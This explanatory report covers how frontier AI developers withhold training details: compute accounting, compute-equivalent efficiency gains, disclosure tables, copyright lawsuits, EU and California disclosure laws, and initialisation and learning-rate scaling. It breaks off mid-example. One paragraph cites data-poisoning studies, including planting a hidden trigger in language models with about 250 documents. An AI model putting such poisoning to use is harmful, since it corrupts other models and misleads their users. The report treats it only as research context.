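# Undisclosed training details as a source of efficiency gains in frontier AI models: weight initialisation, learning-rate schedules and training data

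## How a model is pretrained and how training efficiency is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets. The companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keep much of the training process private, including the weights' starting values, how far each training step moves them, and how the company chose and cleaned the texts the model learns from, as well as which texts those are. These choices affect how much computation is needed to reach a given level of ability. When a new model is better than the last one, outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether its developer used more chips or found a more efficient way to train.

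### A pretraining run from start to finish

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, the corpus. For example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fully describes an older set of runs at OpenAI. The corpus was built from web pages shared on Reddit through links that had earned a minimum score. It contained 20.3 million documents and about 16 billion words. A tokenizer, a program that splits text into units called tokens, turned these into 22.9 billion tokens, roughly 1.4 per word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The team held back 660 million tokens for testing.

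Developers normally set a model's weights to random numbers before training starts. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) followed what they call the standard recipe of GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. They drew the weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and set the biases, which are constants the network adds during its calculations, to zero.

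Training then repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. From the loss the training program computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights w the opposite way:

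w ← w − ηg

The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. In practice, an optimizer such as Adam, which Kaplan and colleagues used for most of their runs, rescales the gradient for each weight before the subtraction. The learning rate usually changes during training. In the 2020 runs, it rose linearly for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. A standard run took 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the corpus.

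A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8. The loss falls during training, quickly at first and then slowly. A loss of 3 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, since e^3 is about 20. This number of tokens is called the perplexity, and it carries the same information as the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as interchangeable. He also treats prediction as equivalent to compression, because a good predictor of text can be used to store it in fewer bits. The run produces a final set of weights.

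Post-training then turns this text predictor into a product. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that teaches the model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

### Counting the computation

Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The usual estimate is

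C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting what happens to a single weight when a single token passes through. On the way forward the network multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations. The way back, which produces the gradient, takes two more products of the same size. One gives the gradient for the weight itself. The other carries the error signal back to the layer's inputs, so that earlier layers can compute their own gradients. That adds 4 operations, for a total of 6. Kaplan and colleagues used this accounting in 2020, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, writes out the three matrix products for a single layer.

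In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute, estimated as six times the product of parameters and tokens, was 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. For comparison, Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOPs.

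The formula leaves out the computation that tokens use to exchange information. In a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every token draws on earlier tokens in the same passage, and the computation this takes per token grows with the length of the passage. As a fraction of the main term, it is about the passage length divided by twelve times the width of the network. With 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, it adds around 5 percent, which is small enough to ignore, but it doubles the forward computation when the passage is twelve times as long as the network is wide. The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. For these models, N must count only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through, so outsiders cannot work out C if a developer announces only the total.

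Models trained with equal compute can perform differently, even with the same architecture and data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the training compute for Gopher, an earlier model, would have been better used on a network a quarter of the size with four times as many tokens, which keeps the product ND, and so C, the same. They tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher. A split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed C is called compute-optimal.

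### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to compare two ways of training. Differences in loss are awkward to use because even large increases in compute reduce the loss only slightly. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues published, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so tripling the compute lowers the loss by only about 5 percent. A change to the training recipe that lowers the loss by 5 percent may therefore look modest, but it is equivalent to nearly tripling the compute.

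In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this measure the compute-equivalent gain. They devised it for techniques that developers apply after pretraining, but it works for any change. To calculate it, researchers train one model without the improvement and another with it, both using compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would have needed to match the second model. The gain is C′/C. Equivalently, if recipe A needs compute C to reach a given level of performance and recipe B needs only C/f, the gain from A to B is f.

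Suppose recipe A reaches a certain loss with 10^24 FLOPs, enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Recipe B, with a better learning-rate schedule and cleaner data, reaches the same loss with 3.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, a gain of 3. Its developer can use less compute to reach that loss, or use the full 10^24 FLOPs and get a model as good as recipe A would have produced with 3 × 10^24, provided the gain is still 3 at that larger size. In the second case, the developer's effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain, is 3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

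In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, while actual compute grew by a factor of 300,000. The remaining factor of 25 came from efficiency gains. Most of this literature is an attempt to estimate the same kind of factor for language models.

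The value of f depends on several decisions, including the choice of performance measure. Davidson and colleagues found that the training behind InstructGPT, which used human examples and preferences, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but gave no improvement on many standard language benchmarks. Pretraining loss is less lopsided, but it allows a fair comparison only on the same test text and with the same tokenizer. If two models were trained on different corpora, the one whose corpus is more like the test text also has an advantage that may have little to do with ability. For that reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, scored their models on benchmarks instead, although this made the results noisier.

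A new recipe will also look better than it is if the older one it is compared with ran at a badly chosen learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes for every architecture they compared, and they still warn that some untested combination of settings could narrow the gaps they measured. Separate gains also do not reliably multiply. In their experiments, multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

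A method of initialising weights or scheduling the learning rate may save few FLOPs in a small run that would have succeeded anyway, yet keep a very large run from breaking down. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of much research on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Measuring the gain on small models will miss most of this benefit.

### Why the gain can depend on scale

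So far f has been a single number, which is safe only if the improvement helps equally at every size. Whether it does is visible in the loss curves. A common model of the relation between loss and compute, set out for instance in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below L∞, because text is never fully predictable. Plotting the loss minus L∞ against compute, with both axes logarithmic, gives a straight line whose steepness is α.

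Take recipe A as the baseline line. If recipe B gives a parallel line below it, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere. Horizontal distance on a logarithmic axis is a ratio of compute, so f is constant. Now suppose that recipe B gives a steeper line, with exponent β greater than α. The lines draw apart as compute increases, and solving for equal loss gives

f(C) = k·C^(1 − α/β)

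where C is the baseline's compute and k is a constant. The gain has become a function of scale.

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" version in which they had undone four later changes, including the learning-rate schedule. The scaling exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, close enough that they treat the efficiency gain as constant across scales. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer's loss fell clearly faster as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

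With those two exponents, every tenfold increase in the baseline's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. To illustrate with the earlier example, a gain of a factor of 3 at 10^24 FLOPs would become about 11 at 10^26 and 0.8 at 10^22. A researcher testing the improvement at the smallest of these scales would see a slight loss and might well discard it. However, the measured lines come from models of under 30 million parameters, so their slopes cannot be relied on to hold across many further orders of magnitude.

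Scale-dependence also means that the measured efficiency gain depends on the compute budget at which a company compares its methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOPs and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the newer model, and reports a gain of a little over 3. But if it had run the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, the 2025 methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The difference is the part of the gain that appeared only because the company also used more compute. Davidson guesses that the rumoured figures of tenfold yearly gains inside companies come from the first calculation.

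### What "algorithmic progress" covers

Writers on AI usually call the growth of f over time "algorithmic progress". Researchers usually estimate it by taking the improvement in models and subtracting what extra training compute would explain. The remainder includes every other cause of improvement, such as a cleaner corpus, and not only the better mathematics or code that the name suggests. For this reason, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress". Its author suspects that better data account for most of the gains, which most published estimates put at several-fold a year. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest the same.

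The remainder can even include compute used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). The essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. By the definition above, that is a more than thirtyfold gain, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Someone who knows the student's N and D, but not where its training text came from, will attribute the whole gain to better training methods.

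Companies evidently think that details of their research are worth protecting. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This suggests that the information is valuable, but doesn't show how valuable. A company with a secret threefold gain in training efficiency and a company with three times the compute can release equally good models, and an outsider could not tell from the models alone which was which. It therefore remains unclear how much of the gain in training efficiency comes from choices that nobody outside the laboratory can see.

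## What developers publish, what they withhold, and what courts and laws have brought out

In 2020 OpenAI published most of what an outsider needed to work out how it had trained its largest model, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the number of parameters (175 billion) and the length of the run (300 billion tokens), which together imply training compute of about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. About 60 percent of the tokens the model saw came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and 22 percent from pages linked on Reddit. Two sets of books made up 8 percent each, and Wikipedia 3 percent. The paper also described the classifier that picked out the better web pages and gave the learning-rate schedule. It did not explain where the two book collections, which it called Books1 and Books2, came from.

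OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld nearly all details of the model's training. It confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. The report does include a few facts about the data because they affected test scores. Part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, was in the pretraining mix, and part of a benchmark called BIG-bench was included by accident. OpenAI also plotted loss against compute, but rescaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1.

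### What seven developers disclose

Most developers now describe a new model in a system card or model card, which deals mainly with abilities and risks. Some also write a technical report. The table below covers one document from each of seven developers: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires; Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025); Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025); Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025); the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024); *Kimi K2* (2025) by the Chinese company Moonshot; and *Olmo 3* (2025) by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Several of these companies have since released newer models.

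| Developer and model | Token count | Data sources | Filtering method | Initialisation | Learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Range only (over 10 trillion) | By type; names only Common Crawl | Kinds of filter, no detail | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | No | By type | Kinds of filter, no detail | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | No | By type | Kinds of filter, no detail | No | No |
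| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | By type | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | No | Brief outline | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Yes | By subject area | In part | Not stated | Yes |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes, with the data | Yes, with the code | Yes, in the code | Yes |

Developers evidently decide separately whether to disclose the training recipe and the data. DeepSeek published the spread of the random starting weights and the learning rate at each stage of the run. None of the three large American companies with closed models publishes these details. DeepSeek said little about its corpus beyond its size and that it had raised the share of mathematics and code. Meta gave token counts for Llama 4 and named a method, MetaP, for choosing initialisation scales and learning rates, but did not explain how it works.

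All four models in the lower half of the table have open weights, so anyone can download the finished network, but only Olmo 3 comes with its training corpus. The downloaded weights are the final values, with no record of the starting values, the size of the training steps or the order in which the texts arrived. Researchers can get a model to repeat some passages it has memorised, which proves that those passages were in the corpus but does not give a full list of its contents. Someone with the weights of DeepSeek-V3 can count its parameters exactly but has to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens.

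The broadest measurement of these habits is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, pointed out that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4.

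Part of the fall may come from how the researchers measured. They rewrote many indicators for 2025 and had to collect information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. But some companies clearly withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed using 6 × 10^23 FLOPs for its flagship model; in 2025 it gave no figure, though it was one of the highest scorers. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies were least open. These are D and C in the formula C = 6ND, so an outsider who knows neither cannot calculate one from the other.

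Twenty of the 100 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* concern data, including the five largest sources of each kind, processing methods, total size, and the mix of languages and subjects. The project's website reports low scores for both data acquisition and data properties in 2025, as in earlier years. Open weights made little difference among the best-known developers. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 overall, while IBM and AI21 Labs, whose flagship models were also open, averaged 81.

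No indicator specifically covers initialisation or the learning-rate schedule. Releasing training code would reveal both, but it earns only one point, so a company could score 99 and keep them secret. The index is good evidence of secrecy about data, but evidence of secrecy about the training recipe has to come from the documents in the table.

### What lawsuits revealed about the books

Courts can compel a company to hand over records that it would never publish. In the United States, this has produced the most detailed account so far of how two developers obtained training text. The account covers only books, because authors brought the cases.

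Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes how Anthropic built a library of books and drew training data from it. From 2021 the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, mostly from Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. Anthropic then trained on various subsets of the library. Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion (also reported by Wan and colleagues).

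Two days after that order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had considered licensing books for its Llama models, but it downloaded them from LibGen and later from Anna's Archive, which combines several pirated libraries. The decision to use LibGen had been escalated to Mark Zuckerberg. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the thirteen authors who sued had not shown that training harmed the market for their work, and he stressed that other plaintiffs might show such harm with better evidence.

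These cases show that two leading companies went to great trouble and legal risk to get books, presumably because they expected a benefit. The rulings do not show what share of the training tokens came from the books or how much extra compute the models would have needed without them. The only price for data in these cases is Anthropic's settlement, which reflects the damages it faced rather than the text's value for training.

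A European case shows how little a plaintiff can prove without such records. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. It was the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the court but does not bind it, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. It therefore treated the questions about training as hypothetical, but still analysed them. It did accept that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users, which a publisher can check from outside.

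### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act is meant to help people in Like Company's position find out what a model was trained on. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-weight models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary is due by the day the model goes on the market. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

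OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, dated the day before the company put the model on the European market. The next table lists the form's main requirements alongside OpenAI's entries.

| Subject | What the provider must give | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
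| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3 percent of the public data of its kind | Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for which media | "Other", with a note on partnerships; all four media |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers, the dates, and the names of the top 10 percent of domains by volume | GPTBot; about March 2013 to May 2026; types of site, no names |
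| User data | Whether the company used it, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | The marketed models that produced it, and a description of any others | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |
| Removal of illegal content | A general description of the measures | Automated filters, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers that "may" be in use |

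The ranges for text are too wide to support an estimate of compute. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000 and would include both the corpus Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 and Chinchilla's. The top range has no upper limit. If a developer trains on 44 trillion tokens and an outsider who sees only the ticked box assumes 11 trillion, the outsider will underestimate compute by a factor of four, even with the right number of parameters, and so overstate the efficiency of the training by the same factor.

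Even an exact figure in that box would not show how many tokens a model processed in training. The figure is the size of the data after cleaning and before training, totalled across all stages from pretraining to post-training. A model that reads the same corpus six times, as the 2020 models nearly did, processes six times as many tokens as the box would record.

The European Commission left out other details on purpose, explaining that it wanted to keep confidential exactly how providers curate data and train models. Providers need not disclose the proportions in which they mix their sources. For licensed data they need only answer yes or no and name the media, and they must list private datasets from other third parties only if their use is already public knowledge. The section on filtering covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, and expressly excludes the selection of data "to increase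 the capability of the model". The form does not cover initialisation or learning rates, because it concerns training content. The law therefore protects as trade secrets the choices most likely to make training cheaper, and requires only enough disclosure for a publisher or an individual to enforce a right.

The entry on synthetic data shows that GPT-6 Astra learned partly from the output of at least three earlier OpenAI models. As with distillation, some of the compute behind the model therefore went into those earlier models. The form has no field for how much of the data was synthetic, so nobody outside OpenAI can correct for this.

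Companies were slow to comply. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since August without a meaningful summary. An exhaustive search described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found five summaries by 12 January 2026. The first versions of OpenAI's forms for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July, the last days before enforcement began.

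The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 public summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the summary form asks for domain names. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl releases new collections periodically, so readers could not look up which pages a model might have been trained on. The group also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain filter, which leaves open whether it did.

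By early December the lab's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, plus 46 models that the lab believed still lacked one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, meaning whether people can act on it. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness; Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C; Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received C and D+, as did Meta's Muse Spark. DeepSeek-V4 received D+ for both, one of the lowest results, although DeepSeek had been unusually open about the recipe of an earlier model. The best grades went to small or publicly minded developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. This supports the conclusion of Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz that a good summary is feasible, though these developers have fewer rivals and may have planned from the start to use data they could name.

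The grades reflect what rightsholders need and are a poor guide to openness in general. For instance, the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for several of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had the best score ever on the Stanford index.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said these developers had not published the form or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine. Even full compliance would produce only lists of domains and clearer descriptions, without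 disclosing the data mix or how the data was selected.

### California's AB 2013

California's law is looser. According to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*, Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that developers must post what the statute calls a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the collection period, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The topics also include the number of data points, for which a general range is enough, and cleaning and processing, which in principle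 is more relevant to efficiency than anything in the European form.

How much California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose depends on the meaning of "high-level", which the statute does not define. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the statute has no provision on trade secrets, and the law firm Davis+Gilbert found no specific penalty in it. OpenAI's first filing was a short document that touches on each of the required topics, according to Goodwin (2026). PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly and gave far less than a detailed account of particular datasets.

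xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court instead. In a suit filed at the end of December 2025 it argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). By its reasoning, a law that forces it to reveal them takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest on its face but the arguments worth watching, because companies could use them again elsewhere.

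In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. The judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had every reason to show the court how valuable its secrets were, but did not do so to the judge's satisfaction. Details might have strengthened its case, but a company that sues to protect secrets will also hesitate to describe them. In May xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the ruling (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). Supporters of the law filed briefs in July, among them the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page on the case by the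 policy group CAIDP, lists the appeal court's opinion as due later in the year. xAI has filed summaries under the European rules, and the AI Accountability Lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C for usefulness, a better grade than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Why developers keep the details private

Commercial advantage is the most obvious motive for secrecy, and it fits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold about their training methods, since a rival could copy a learning-rate schedule or a filtering method in days. It is less clear why DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their schedules. They may gain more from reputation and from outside developers adopting their models than they lose to imitators, or the published settings may be ordinary ones of little value to anyone. Competition also seems a weak reason to hide the names of websites in the training data, since any company can crawl them,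 though a list ordered by volume would show which sites a developer values.

Fear of copyright claims explains the secrecy about sources much better, and the history of Llama offers some evidence. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta, 2023) included a full table of the training data, which listed Books3, a collection of pirated books. The writers who brought *Kadrey v. Meta* in July 2023 used that table in their complaint. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it again disclosed the token count and learning-rate schedule, but described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The suit came too late to have caused that decision by itself, but OpenAI already faced similar claims, and Meta's lawyers could anticipate more. For Llama 3, Meta gave the size of the corpus, about 15 trillion tokens, but again no inventory. The AI Accountability Lab similarly found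 that the European summaries mention none of the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. The $1.5 billion settlement already on record gives companies reason enough to withhold their sources.

Safety, which OpenAI cited for GPT-4, could justify keeping a training recipe secret, because cheaper training would help anyone who wants to build a dangerous model. But competition is a reason to withhold the same details, so it is impossible to tell from the documents which reason decides. Safety does not explain why companies also withhold details that have no bearing on dangerous abilities, such as the names of publishers that license their archives. Midjourney tied for last place in the Stanford index, although its image generators raise little of the concern that OpenAI had in mind.

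Another argument for withholding data sources is the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text for a model to learn from. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01 percent of a large image dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. A developer therefore has some reason not to announce which obscure sites it will crawl next month. But attackers already know that nearly everyone uses Common Crawl, and a developer could name the version it used last year without helping them much.

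Of the details developers withhold, the number of training tokens is the hardest to explain by anything other than competition. Publishing it would not infringe copyright or help anyone poison the training data, and Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all published theirs. Rivals could use it to see how long a developer finds it worthwhile to train a model and, with the number of parameters, to work out how much compute the training took.

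## Weight initialisation and the transfer of settings from small models to large ones

Secrecy about a model's starting weights matters even though training changes them, because a network whose weights start at the wrong scale can fail to learn at all. The mathematics of choosing that scale has also led to a method for tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a much larger one, where trial and error would cost too much.

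### Keeping signals at a constant size

A linear layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The number of inputs, n, is the layer's fan-in. Suppose the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Products of different terms then average out to zero, so the variance of y is the sum of the mean squares of its n terms:

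Var(y) = n · σ² · E[x²]

where E[x²] is the mean square of the inputs. The output has the same typical size as the input if nσ² = 1. The weights should therefore start with a variance of 1/n, or a standard deviation of 1/√n.

Many developers have instead used a standard deviation of 0.02 at any width (the number of values the network carries for each token). With 4,096 inputs, nσ² is 4,096 × 0.0004, or about 1.64, so each layer raises the variance by 64 percent. A plain stack of 32 such layers would multiply it by about 7 million, whereas a standard deviation of 1/64 would leave it unchanged. At a width of 1,024, a standard deviation of 0.02 reduces the variance to 41 percent of its previous value at each layer. Gradients grow or shrink in a similar way as they pass back through the network.

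*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) applied this reasoning to image-recognition networks that set negative values to zero between layers. That step halves the mean square, so the weights need a variance of 2/n to compensate. A shallow network can still train well if the variance is somewhat off. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a test of 25 starting standard deviations, between 0.0001 and 10, on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Training went smoothly from about 0.01 to 0.1.

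### What normalisation and residual connections change

A Transformer contains normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size before each block of computation, so the factor of 1.64 does not compound as it would in a plain stack of linear layers. This makes the network much less sensitive to the starting scale. According to *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an open mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek used a standard deviation of 0.006 for two of its earlier models. At a width of 4,096, that would leave only 15 percent of the variance after each layer if nothing restored it. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of less than a factor of 2 from better normalisation in their small-scale experiments.

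Transformers also have residual connections, so each block adds its result to a running signal instead of replacing it. If every block adds an independent contribution of the same variance, the total variance added grows in proportion to the number of blocks. A network with N layers has 2N of these additions, because each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Multiplying the starting weights at the end of each block by 1/√(2N) keeps this total constant as N changes. For 32 layers, the factor is 1/8. *Deep Residual Networks and Weight Initialization* (2017) derived a similar rule, in which the variance of the weights is proportional to 1/(width × depth).

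Developers have not settled on this rule. *Spike No More* (2023) recommends small starting weights inside the blocks, together with large embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), to prevent sudden jumps in the loss. But *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) points out that an update of a given size changes a small matrix proportionally more, which makes such matrices fragile. Two teams have since gone back to a single standard deviation for all weights. Ai2 did so in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and reported more stable training. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a model with 200 billion parameters, reports fewer gradient spikes with a single standard deviation than with the depth-scaled default of Megatron, a widely used training library.

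### Scaling the updates as well as the starting weights

The variance rule controls the network only before its first training step. After that, the learning rate also matters, and its best value usually depends on the model's size. A guide by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, plots the peak learning rates that developers chose for GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher and other models. The developers had found these rates by expensive manual tuning, and the rates were lower for wider models.

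*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this that uses the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width. The rules are meant to make each layer's output change by about the same amount per step in a narrow network as in a wide one.

The rules follow from how a weighted sum of n inputs grows with n. Before training, the weights are independent of the inputs, so the terms of the sum partly cancel and the total grows only as √n. The gradient depends on the inputs, so weight updates align with them and their effects add up in proportion to n. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. A single step therefore changes the output by an amount proportional to nη, and η must shrink as 1/n to keep that change constant.

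This applies to the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token without summing over the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. The output layer does sum over the width and needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n. Its weights also become correlated with the signal during training, so μP starts them smaller, with a variance proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n. For a similar reason, μP divides attention scores by d instead of the usual √d, where d is the length of the vectors being compared.

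Suppose a developer tunes a model of width 256 and finds that a standard deviation of 0.0625 (1/√256) and a learning rate of 0.004 work best in all layers. The target model has a width of 8,192, which is 32 times as large. Under Adam, the settings become:

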